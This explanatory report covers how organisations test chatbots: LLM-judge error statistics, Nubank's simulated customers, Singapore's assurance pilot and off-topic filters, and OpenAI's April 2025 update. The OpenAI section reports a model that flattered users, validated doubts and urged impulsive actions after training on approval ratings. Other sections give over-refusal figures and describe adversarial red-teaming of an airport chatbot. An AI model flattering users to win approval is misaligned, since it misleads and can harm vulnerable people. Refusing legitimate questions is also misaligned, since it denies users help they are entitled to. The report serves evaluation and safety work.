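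When errors are rare, a judge replaces even fewer expert labels. If only 1% of answers contained a critical error, tuned PPI with the judge that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would make 500 expert labels as precise as about 555 without a judge. Ordinary PPI would give a margin of ±1.9 points, compared with ±0.9 from the expert labels alone, because false alarms would greatly outnumber errors. A team that wants to show that critical errors are below a limit will therefore need nearly as many expert reviews with a judge as without one.

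PPI can also fail if the experts' sample does not represent the traffic. Suppose the team keeps using its old correction of 3.4 points while the true error rate climbs to 20%. The judge still catches 80% of errors and passes 94% of good answers, and now flags 20.6% of all answers. Subtracting 3.4 points gives an estimate of 17.2%. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity instead gives 20%, which is Lee and colleagues' main argument for that method.

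That argument assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when they differ between the models being judged. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models increased that false gap to 33 points. Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model got the order right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. An organisation that changes its chatbot's model should therefore have experts label a new sample, even if the judge stays the same. Fiedler also wants anyone who publishes a judge's results to report its sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and the number of human labels behind them.

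### Simulated customers

Before a new version launches, the judges have no real conversations with it to score. Nubank's second study, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), examines how well simulated conversations can replace them. It used a simulator called Snowglobe, in which a language model plays a customer with a problem to solve and a style of writing, and reacts to what the agent says. When the agent tries to look up a card or order a new one, the simulator intercepts the request and returns an invented but plausible result. This keeps the tests from touching real accounts, but it also means they don't check whether the bank's own systems work.

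To test how realistic the simulator was, the team used four versions of the card-delivery agent that had already served customers. For each version, it took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones, and the same five judges scored both sets. The team also built a simpler simulator from two prompts, one for the customer and one for the tool results. The table gives the average failure rate on the five checks.

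| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in between. The simple simulator ranked the best version last. The correlation between Snowglobe's failure rates and the real ones is 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high, but it is based on only four versions. If there were no relationship, four points would still give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 26% of the time. A random ranking of four versions would come at least as close to the true order one time in six. The judges' errors also affect both sets of failure rates, so the match doesn't show that experts would have ranked the versions the same way.

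Seven domain experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with the newest version, without knowing which were which. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones. Simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, against 19 for real customers, and sent six messages instead of three. An agent that copes well with simulated customers may therefore still struggle with someone who types only "card didn't come".

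A simulator can be useful for screening if it exposes large differences between versions, even if its simulated customers can be told apart from real ones. Nubank next used its simulator on a broader card-management agent. Across five simulated versions, the share of conversations with an unnecessary transfer to a human ranged from 16.0% to 34.0%. The best version's rate was 6.4 percentage points lower than the first's, but that gap could be chance if each figure comes from 250 conversations, as in the earlier comparison.

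The team also screened 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Experts would have needed over 1,000 hours to read them at four minutes each. The team chose Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, which left 22.6% of conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for the existing model, GPT-5.2. But Qwen failed the check on retrieving the card's status in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The team revised the prompt to reduce those failures before any customer used the new model. Finding such a serious and specific fault before it affected customers is the study's best evidence for simulation.

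Two A/B tests with real customers followed. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Live comparison | Change in share served without a human | Change in satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Card-management agent against card-delivery agent | +4.9 points (4.1 to 5.7) | +36.7 points (32.8 to 40.6) |
| Qwen3.5 against the previous model | +8.8 points (8.0 to 9.7) | −1.2 points (−4.0 to 1.6) |

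These are good results for the agents, but neither test measures how much the simulation contributed. The first only compares a new agent with its predecessor. To test the screening, Nubank could have given a small share of customers a version it had rejected after simulation, and compared the results with those of the version it chose. Unlike T-Tech's test, neither includes an error rate from experts, and satisfaction scores can't replace one.

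Alcobaça and colleagues also report that development became 4.8 times faster per version, since ten versions of the first agent took 212 days and five versions of the second took 22. But the second agent started with the first one's prompts and tools, so the speedup can't all be credited to simulation. Two co-authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe and benefits from a favourable result. The paper reports the simulator's weaknesses, including the wordy customers and the swapped ranking, but an independent test with more versions would be more convincing.

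### Judging everything or reading a sample

Some developers prefer to have a judge score all of a chatbot's traffic, while others trust a small sample read by experts more. The strongest argument for the judge is that it can catch faults a sample will probably miss. If 20 of a bank's 20,000 weekly answers share a serious fault, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 would flag about 16 of the 20, possibly within minutes. It can also compare dozens of versions before launch, score every topic separately, and supply the steady scores an automatic alarm needs.

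Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that human labels are slow and costly to collect, and that disagreement between reviewers makes results hard to reproduce. Even *EuroExec* (2026), which found human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks, acknowledges that a second group of experts would produce different numbers and that the original experts may not be available when a new model comes out. An automated judge with fixed instructions can rescore old answers at any time.

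One reason to read a sample by hand is that a judge's errors are systematic, so scoring more answers doesn't average them out. A judge can score 50,000 answers and give a rate of 12.0% ± 0.3 when the true rate is about 9%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation systems treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections. Developers who keep revising a prompt until the answers pass the judge may also end up with answers that don't satisfy the customer. The gap between T-Tech's judge and its assessors shows how far the two standards can differ.

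A judge that works well on one task may also do poorly on another. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used the newer GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and the model matched their choice in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. To find out how good its judge is, an organisation has to have experts label a random sample of its own traffic, and those labels alone already give an unbiased estimate of the chatbot's error rate.

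The expert sample is the better basis for the published error rate, especially for critical errors. A judge can make that estimate more precise but can't replace the sample. The judge is hard to do without for comparing versions and searching the traffic for faults, provided someone has time to deal with its flags. With a specificity of 0.95, the judge that finds 16 of the bank's 20 serious faults also flags about 1,000 good answers. The weekly plan allows for reviewing 70 flagged answers. If these were picked at random from the flags, they would include about one of the 16 faults. The bank would need a judge with far fewer false alarms, or a second judge to sort the flags by how much harm each answer could do.

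## Singapore: testing whether a chatbot stays within its subject

An LLM judge that checks only for errors will pass a correct answer to a question the chatbot should have declined. Catching such answers takes separate tests, which public bodies in Singapore have written about extensively. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed applications built on language models. IMDA included the lessons in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines.

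Every application in the pilot had to be in use or intended for use, and its tester had to come from outside the organisation. Only five of the 17 applications served customers or the public. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many of the pairs of testers and organisations spent 50 to 100 hours on the work.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's main report, the organisers did not ask to see the test results. That may have made it easier to recruit companies, but it means the pilot shows how firms test their applications, not how well the applications performed.

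### UOB's internal assistant

Selected employees at United Overseas Bank (UOB) can put questions to an assistant, which answers them using companies' public documents, such as financial statements and sustainability reports. The employees check and correct the answers before using them. The accounting firm PwC tested the assistant for accuracy, completeness and consistency.

The AI Verify Foundation's case study gives two accounts of where the correct answers came from. Its summary says subject experts validated them. But the implementation section says the bank's own questions and expert-validated answers were confidential, so PwC wrote new questions and answers on ten arbitrarily chosen companies, and the bank reviewed them. The case study does not say who at the bank reviewed them or how many answers they changed.

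For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, PwC compared the assistant's answers with the correct ones. For longer answers, software split the text into clauses and searched the company's document for relevant passages. If a passage conflicted with a clause, an LLM judge marked the clause as a contradiction. If the search found no relevant passage, the clause counted as a hallucination (an invented claim). A true statement could therefore be counted as a hallucination if the search missed the passage that supported it.

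PwC also ran the same prompts several times and measured how often the assistant gave its most common answer. If the right answer is yes, and the assistant says no in eight of ten runs and yes in the other two, it is 80% consistent but only 20% accurate. PwC's alternative measure, the share of runs that give the correct answer, is more useful to a bank.

The case study contains no scores. Its main finding is that a bank needs a realistic copy of its system for testing. PwC could not use the bank's actual prompts, and someone had to enter each question by hand in a separate test environment. The AI Verify Foundation therefore treats the results as only a proxy for the assistant's performance in real use. The test took about 520 hours of PwC's time and 80 of the bank's. The test did not cover questions outside the assistant's scope, which are probably a smaller risk here because employees choose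 their prompts from a library.

### Changi Airport's AskMax

AskMax answers the public's questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport at Changi Airport. One filter screens each message for irrelevant or inappropriate requests, and another checks the answer before the user sees it.

Two firms tested the airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval, from Paris, sent about 27,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful content in six categories, including hate and illegal activities. Its software revised the prompts in response to the chatbot's replies. An LLM scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps an attack needed to succeed. According to the AI Verify Foundation's case study, there is no accepted standard for how many steps an attack should need before a public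 chatbot is considered safe enough, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations.

Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated about 100 conversations on each of the airport's topics. Three automated judges checked for hallucinations, toxic language and over-refusal, which means declining to answer a question when the airport's documents contain the answer. The firm adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until they applied the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Its staff then reviewed a sample of conversations from every topic to verify the judges' verdicts.

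Even if all 100 conversations on a topic passed, the failure rate on that topic could be as high as 3%, although the case study describes 100 per topic as statistically robust. Simulated travellers also may not write like real ones.

During the simulations, the team noticed recurring patterns in the chatbot's behaviour and changed its testing priorities. The case study does not describe the patterns or give any failure rates. It also omits the number of topics, the size of the human-reviewed sample and how often the reviewers agreed with the judges. Neither firm reported how often AskMax answers harmless off-topic questions, such as requests for homework help.

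### Experts and judges in the pilot

Human review and LLM judging were the most common ways of scoring answers. The AI Verify Foundation's table shows human review in 14 of the 17 cases and LLM judging in 13, but its text reverses the two figures. Either way, at least ten cases used both.

The Foundation concludes that large-scale testing needs LLM judges, but that people must calibrate them extensively and keep checking for "silent failures". It also finds that organisations underestimate how much work they will need from experts, who help to choose the risks and measures, label test data, check the judges and interpret the results. Finding or creating suitable test data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases, and getting access to experts was a problem in four.

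Experts also need to decide what a judge should measure. Faithfulness, another name for groundedness, can mean that the documents support an answer or only that they don't contradict it. If a chatbot invents a lounge's opening hours and the documents don't mention any, the answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second. A judge may also give every fact equal weight. A summary of a colonoscopy report could then score well even if it left out the number of polyps, an omission that might make it useless to a doctor.

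The pilot report also includes a contribution from Guardrails AI that wrongly says about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is only 63%, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. IMDA repeats the error in a footnote. The correct figure strengthens their shared point that teams cannot rely on large numbers of routine prompts to find very rare failures.

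### Setting the pass mark and building the test set

IMDA advises organisations to choose the risks that matter for their application and set a threshold for each before testing. For severe or irreversible harm, such as illegal content or a bad response to someone who mentions self-harm, the application should pass every test prompt. For other risks, the organisation can require it to do at least as well as human staff, similar applications, the underlying model or the previous version.

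An organisation may change a threshold after seeing the results if it has evidence for the change and documents it. This makes sense when the failures are more serious than expected. But relaxing the threshold risks fitting it to the results, as the University of Notre Dame warns, so someone outside the team should approve any such change.

Litmus, a testing service from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), offers government bodies 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. If an agency ran all 1,600, its chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses and still reach the threshold, but the agency would have to investigate even one case of harmful specialised advice.

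IMDA recommends testing with realistic questions that experts have helped to write, with at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one. These sets are large enough to find common faults, but the smaller ones are a weak basis for judging whether a chatbot meets a 95% threshold. A chatbot that fails 10% of the time has an 11% chance of reaching 95% on 50 prompts, compared with less than 1% on 200.

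### Testing the edge of the scope

A team tests what IMDA calls out-of-domain topics by asking questions that the chatbot should decline. A simple program can check for refusals if the chatbot always declines in the same words, but if the wording varies, an LLM judge has to decide whether the reply is a refusal. IMDA recommends concentrating on requests that sound relevant but that the chatbot should refuse. For example, testers might ask a flight-booking chatbot to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket.

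Before each release of AskCR, a chatbot for members of an American consumer organisation, domain experts graded its answers to almost 400 questions. According to Consumer Reports' *A Responsible Approach to Generative AI Development*, these included questions about guns, which need a considered reply even though the organisation does not review guns. The tests also showed that AskCR was answering a question about motor oils, a subject within its scope, from the model's general knowledge instead of the approved source, the organisation's own article.

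GovTech's open-source tool KnowOrNot tests for this second problem. It writes questions and answers from an organisation's documents, removes one piece of information at a time, and checks whether the chatbot still answers the question that depended on it. If the tool removes the paragraph about a loan's early repayment charge and the chatbot still states a charge, the chatbot must have invented the figure or taken it from its training data.

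### Five ways to catch an off-scope request

The first is a written scope with examples on both sides of the line. A bank's might include these:

| Customer's message | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cost to repay my loan early? | Yes | The bank publishes the charge |
| Should I use my savings to repay my loan? | No | This is personal financial advice |
| My mother has died. How do I close her account? | Yes | The bank has a procedure for this |
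| My mother has died. How do I contest her will? | No | This is legal advice |

The two examples in each pair share much of their wording, so a filter for forbidden words would have difficulty distinguishing them. If the bank's experts disagree about an example, they should settle the rule before anyone tests the chatbot against it.

The second method is to state the chatbot's scope in the model's instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions in *OffTopicEval*. The team, which included an IMDA researcher, wrote instructions for 21 specialised chatbots. Each set listed permitted and forbidden requests and included a standard refusal. The team then asked each chatbot questions within its scope and unrelated exam questions.

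| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

A test that measured only refusals of off-topic questions would have ranked GPT-4o mini above Claude Opus 4.1, even though GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The test was easier than real traffic in one respect, because it included only in-scope questions that all three human reviewers had classified the same way. Most of the models refused far fewer off-topic questions when the researchers disguised them as relevant.

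Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each message to follow the original instructions. Llama 3.3 then refused 98.4% of the unrelated questions and still accepted 98.3% of the in-scope ones. But the same reminder reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-scope questions from 96.7% to 56.6%.

A third method uses a separate classifier to check whether a message fits the chatbot's purpose before the main model answers. GOV.UK Chat's router does a similar job. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a help desk for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. The help desk uses a small language-model call to turn away sales pitches and job applications. Its main model is also instructed to tell users when the retrieved documents do not contain an answer.

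A fourth check uses retrieval scores. Software converts the message and the document passages into lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are. The tourism chatbot in *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism* (2025) requires the best-matching passage to score at least 0.70. A low score can mean that the question is out of scope, but it can also mean that a document is missing or the customer used unusual words. A high score doesn't prove that the chatbot should answer, either. "Should I use my savings to repay my loan?" asks for personal advice but will closely match the bank's loan terms.

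Finally, a guardrail can check the finished answer. This is the only one of the five that can catch off-scope advice in a reply to a legitimate question, like the chatbot's comment about savings in the earlier loan example. In *Carolina Guide* (2026), a system that answers questions about university policies, the final check corrects minor violations and rejects answers with major ones. If the system turns away a question as off-scope but finds related material in its documents, it suggests clickable rewordings, which makes a wrong refusal less of a nuisance.

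### GovTech's off-topic detector

A new chatbot has no real messages to train a classifier on. At GovTech, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) generated artificial ones instead, as described in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. GPT-4o wrote more than two million pairs, each containing a chatbot's instructions and a user's message. The messages were balanced between on-topic and off-topic and varied in subject, length, style and language.

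The researchers then trained two small models to estimate the probability that a message is off-topic for a given set of instructions. One processes the instructions and message together, and the other processes them separately and then compares them. Because the instructions are part of the input, the same filter can serve a health chatbot and a tax chatbot without retraining. The table shows results on 17,201 artificial pairs kept for testing.

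| Method | Off-topic messages caught | Blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained filter, texts read together | 99% | 99% |
| Trained filter, texts processed separately | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini asked to classify the message | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic messages | 97% | 94% |
| Similarity score without training | 42% | 97% |

The trained filters are accurate and fast, taking about 0.03 seconds per message on an older graphics chip. But the test messages came from the same model as the training messages. On messages written by Llama 3.1, the better filter caught 94%. On three outside collections of harmful requests, which are off-topic for almost any specialised chatbot, it caught between 74% and 83%. Chua and colleagues also tested mainly in English and on single messages, so the results may not hold for long conversations or for Singapore's other official languages.

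GovTech has used the detector internally since September 2024 and has made the models and data public. Organisations typically set it to block messages whose off-topic probability is above a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold and retraining the detector once real messages are available, but they do not report its error rates in real use. Later work has mostly extended the testing. KnowOrNot checks what a model does when its documents lack the answer, and Lei and colleagues measure how well the main model keeps to its scope without a separate filter.

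IBM researchers took a second approach in *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025). A language model uses an organisation's description of its application's purpose to write examples of relevant and irrelevant messages, and another model uses these examples to classify real messages. This method was 83% accurate on artificial messages about software development, compared with 66% when it used the same examples for every application. Without examples, the model classified every message as relevant.

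In another version, an LLM judge scores each message's relevance, and the system compares a rolling average of the scores with a threshold. This version was 86% accurate. An average can show that users are asking more off-topic questions, but it is poorly suited to blocking a single one. If relevant messages score 9 and irrelevant ones score 1, one irrelevant message among 50 lowers the average only from 9 to 8.84.

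Tirupathi and colleagues call any off-topic message "drift", even a single question about football. The term usually means a change over time, such as a rise in the share of football questions from 2% to 20%.

### Why most blocked messages can be legitimate

All these detectors look better on balanced test data than they would on most chatbots' traffic, where off-scope messages are usually a small minority. Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 10,000 messages, 200 of them off-scope, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 3% of the rest. The filter would block 180 off-scope messages and 294 in-scope ones.

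| | Off-scope | In scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| Not blocked | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 474 blocks (38%) are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind of message, 97% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. Even if a filter matched GovTech's best test results, catching 99% and wrongly blocking about 1%, only about two-thirds of its blocks on the bank's traffic would be correct. If the 86% accurate version of GAF-Guard were equally good at recognising both kinds of message, only 11% of its blocks would be correct.

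The AI Verify Foundation lists Changi Airport's measure of over-refusal as the percentage of refused requests that turn out to be within the chatbot's remit. For the bank's filter, that figure would be 62%, although the filter turns away only 3% of legitimate questions. A report should give both figures, because the first measures how far the bank can trust a block and the second how many customers the filter inconveniences.

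A filter may not be worth adding to a strong model. If GPT-5 did as well on the bank's messages as in Lei and colleagues' test, it would let through about three of the 200 off-scope messages and wrongly refuse about 93 of the others with instructions alone. If the filter's mistakes were independent of GPT-5's, adding it would reduce the three to less than one but raise wrong refusals to about 384. Real off-scope messages are harder to recognise than exam questions, so the filter might help more than this suggests. IMDA recommends testing an application with and without each component, which would show whether a filter is worth adding to a particular chatbot.

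### Reviewing what the filter lets through

Reviewers need random samples of both blocked and unblocked messages, just as they need samples of both the answers an LLM judge flags and those it doesn't. If a filter blocked ten obvious off-scope messages and let through 190 others, someone who read only the blocked messages would find no errors.

Off-scope messages that the filter missed are hard to find because they are rare. A random sample of 300 from the 9,526 unblocked messages has only a 47% chance of including any of the 20. The bank can improve its chances by sampling more heavily from messages that scored just below the filter's threshold. Suppose 500 of the unblocked messages scored in that range, and 15 of the 20 misses are among them. Reviewing a random 250 of those would find about seven or eight misses. Reviewers still need a smaller random sample of the low-scoring messages, because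 the filter may have given some off-scope requests low scores. To estimate the total number of misses, the bank then weights the two groups as it did the loan answers.

The scores also help explain why the filter missed a message. If the score was just below the threshold, lowering the threshold may solve the problem, but the filter will also wrongly block more messages. If the score was close to zero, the filter needs new training examples. Reviewers should also read the chatbot's reply, since the model may have declined a request that the filter let through, or added off-scope advice to a legitimate answer.

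IMDA recommends retesting the chatbot regularly after launch with a small part of the original test set, and repeating the tests after a significant change to the model, instructions or features. User feedback may show that the test set needs new questions. The small test takes few resources but will reveal only large drops in quality. IMDA does not suggest how many live answers an organisation should review.

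The chatbot's scope can also change. If the bank starts selling travel insurance, the chatbot may need to answer questions about lost luggage that it used to decline. A classifier like GovTech's may need only a new description of the chatbot's purpose, but someone also has to update the expected answers in the test set, or the chatbot will fail the test for answering questions it should now answer.

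## ChatGPT in April 2025: an update released over expert testers' doubts

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. Some of its expert testers had sensed a problem before the release, but the automated test results looked good and users in a small live trial liked the new version. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after releasing it.

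### How users' approval entered the training

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's default version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored highly. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

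Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when someone mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

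### What OpenAI checked before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on review | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged its behaviour | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Not published separately, but a model must pass before launch |
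| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI said its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. Three employees said the team had created a chat channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, in which case the people deciding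 on the launch may have heard only a vague complaint about tone.

OpenAI had to choose between those impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". In its two public accounts, OpenAI does not name the person who decided or mention any extra test to find out what was bothering the testers.

### Why users may approve of a bad answer

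Users' ratings work reasonably well for faults that annoy people. Someone who receives broken code will usually notice and may press thumbs-down. Flattery is harder to catch this way because the user may enjoy it.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their business plans, and 300 of the plans are bad. A candid version tells those 300 people so. 40% of them approve of the answer, as do 80% of the people with good plans, so overall approval is 68%. A flattering version praises every plan, and 80% of all users approve, which is 12 points higher even though 300 people received bad advice.

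The A/B test was also not an independent check on the training, because OpenAI relied partly on thumbs ratings for both. If a model learns to win approval by flattering people, a test that counts approval will show an improvement. Four employees said users were also more likely to return daily to HH, but people may come back for praise as readily as for useful answers. At T-Tech, satisfaction had not risen when experts found far fewer errors, and in OpenAI's test approval favoured a version whose answers were worse.

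The harm from flattery may become clear only later. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a chatbot that always echoed users' beliefs with one that corrected their mistaken ones, and found that the first misled novices trying to solve problems. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of users' discussions, describes a person who was convinced by ChatGPT that a project would succeed and later felt foolish for trusting it. If that person had given the praise a thumbs-up on the day, it would have counted as a success. About 10% of the discussions analysed expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and one participant defended affirmation as a legitimate technique in therapy. A test therefore has to distinguish supporting a person from agreeing with a false belief or a bad plan.

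### Discovery and withdrawal

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. Staff watched the feedback and internal data over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

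The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so they don't prove that most users disliked HH. These vocal users may have been better at spotting the pattern than someone rating a single answer. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

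The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A test that only compares a new version with the previous one can miss a fault they share, so the team also needs to check each version against a fixed limit.

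OpenAI's live monitoring did not cover this kind of harm either. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases were not confined to the few days when HH was live, so they are better evidence of the gap in monitoring than of the April update's effects.

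### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its automated and live tests, and publish the known limitations of each update. In some cases, it would first offer an "alpha" version to volunteers.

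OpenAI reported a sycophancy test with its next major model, in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives a score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement, where lower is better. OpenAI also scored a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users.

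This was a much better use of an A/B test, because it measured the fault instead of users' approval. But OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, the sample size or how well the scoring agreed with human reviewers. It had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. If OpenAI used the same scoring method to evaluate the finished model, part of the improvement may be limited to the kinds of flattery the method can detect.

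*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users missed GPT-4o and that OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. Users had grown attached to its manner, and flattery may have been only part of the reason. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message was linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A team under such pressure will find it hard to give a behaviour test more weight than a usage figure.

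OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, and then made tests for emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania part of its standard review before release. By March 2026 it was testing for emotional reliance with simulated users in long conversations, according to its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). These tests overlap with a test for sycophancy but don't replace it, since a chatbot can praise a bad business plan without making the user emotionally reliant on the chatbot. The GPT-5.3 card has no separate sycophancy score, and neither do the safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), though OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally.

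Those two cards also don't mention an alpha test or hands-on testers' verdicts, so they offer no evidence that OpenAI kept those promises. They report where a new model did worse than its predecessor, which partly fulfils the promise to publish limitations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block even internal use of a model, but OpenAI introduced them because of that model's hacking ability and autonomy rather than how it treats users.

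OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3 Instant also conflicted. The model did worse than its predecessor on stored and simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during live experiments. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This decision had a better basis than the one in April 2025, because the live review looked directly for harmful responses. But OpenAI did not publish how many conversations it reviewed, and a small review could easily miss an increase in such rare responses.

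OpenAI has since developed a method that could catch a fault like HH's before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write another. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the method's predictions of how often unwanted behaviours would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. OpenAI does not name sycophancy among the 20 behaviours it tracked, which were drawn from misaligned conduct and prohibited content. The method could measure sycophancy, but replaying one response at a time might miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

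### Making a tester's doubt usable

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers, given the information it had then. Experts can dislike a new version merely because it is unfamiliar, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well.

If 20 of every 100 updates have a serious behaviour fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the good ones, they will object to 16 faulty updates and 24 good ones. A company that blocks all 40 will be wrong more often than right, but one that ignores the objections will release 16 faulty updates it was warned about. A favourable A/B test can't show whether the testers are right if users like flattering versions at least as much as candid ones.

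A quick test of the particular concern would be more useful than either policy, but the team can only design one if the testers write down specifically what bothers them. A tester who reports that the model "praised an obviously bad plan in four of six conversations", and attaches the conversations, gives the team something to test, unlike one who writes only that "it feels off".

The team can then add the concern to its rubric. Anthropic used software to check for sycophancy in a 2026 study of people seeking personal guidance from Claude, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The software checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It flagged sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A sample should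 therefore cover the subjects where sycophancy is most likely.

Factual questions allow a stricter test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses SycEval, which first records whether the model answers correctly. It then disputes the answer in four increasingly forceful ways, from a simple objection to a citation, and counts how often the model abandons a right answer for a wrong one. A bank could use the same method to check whether its chatbot stops mentioning a loan charge when a customer insists there isn't one.

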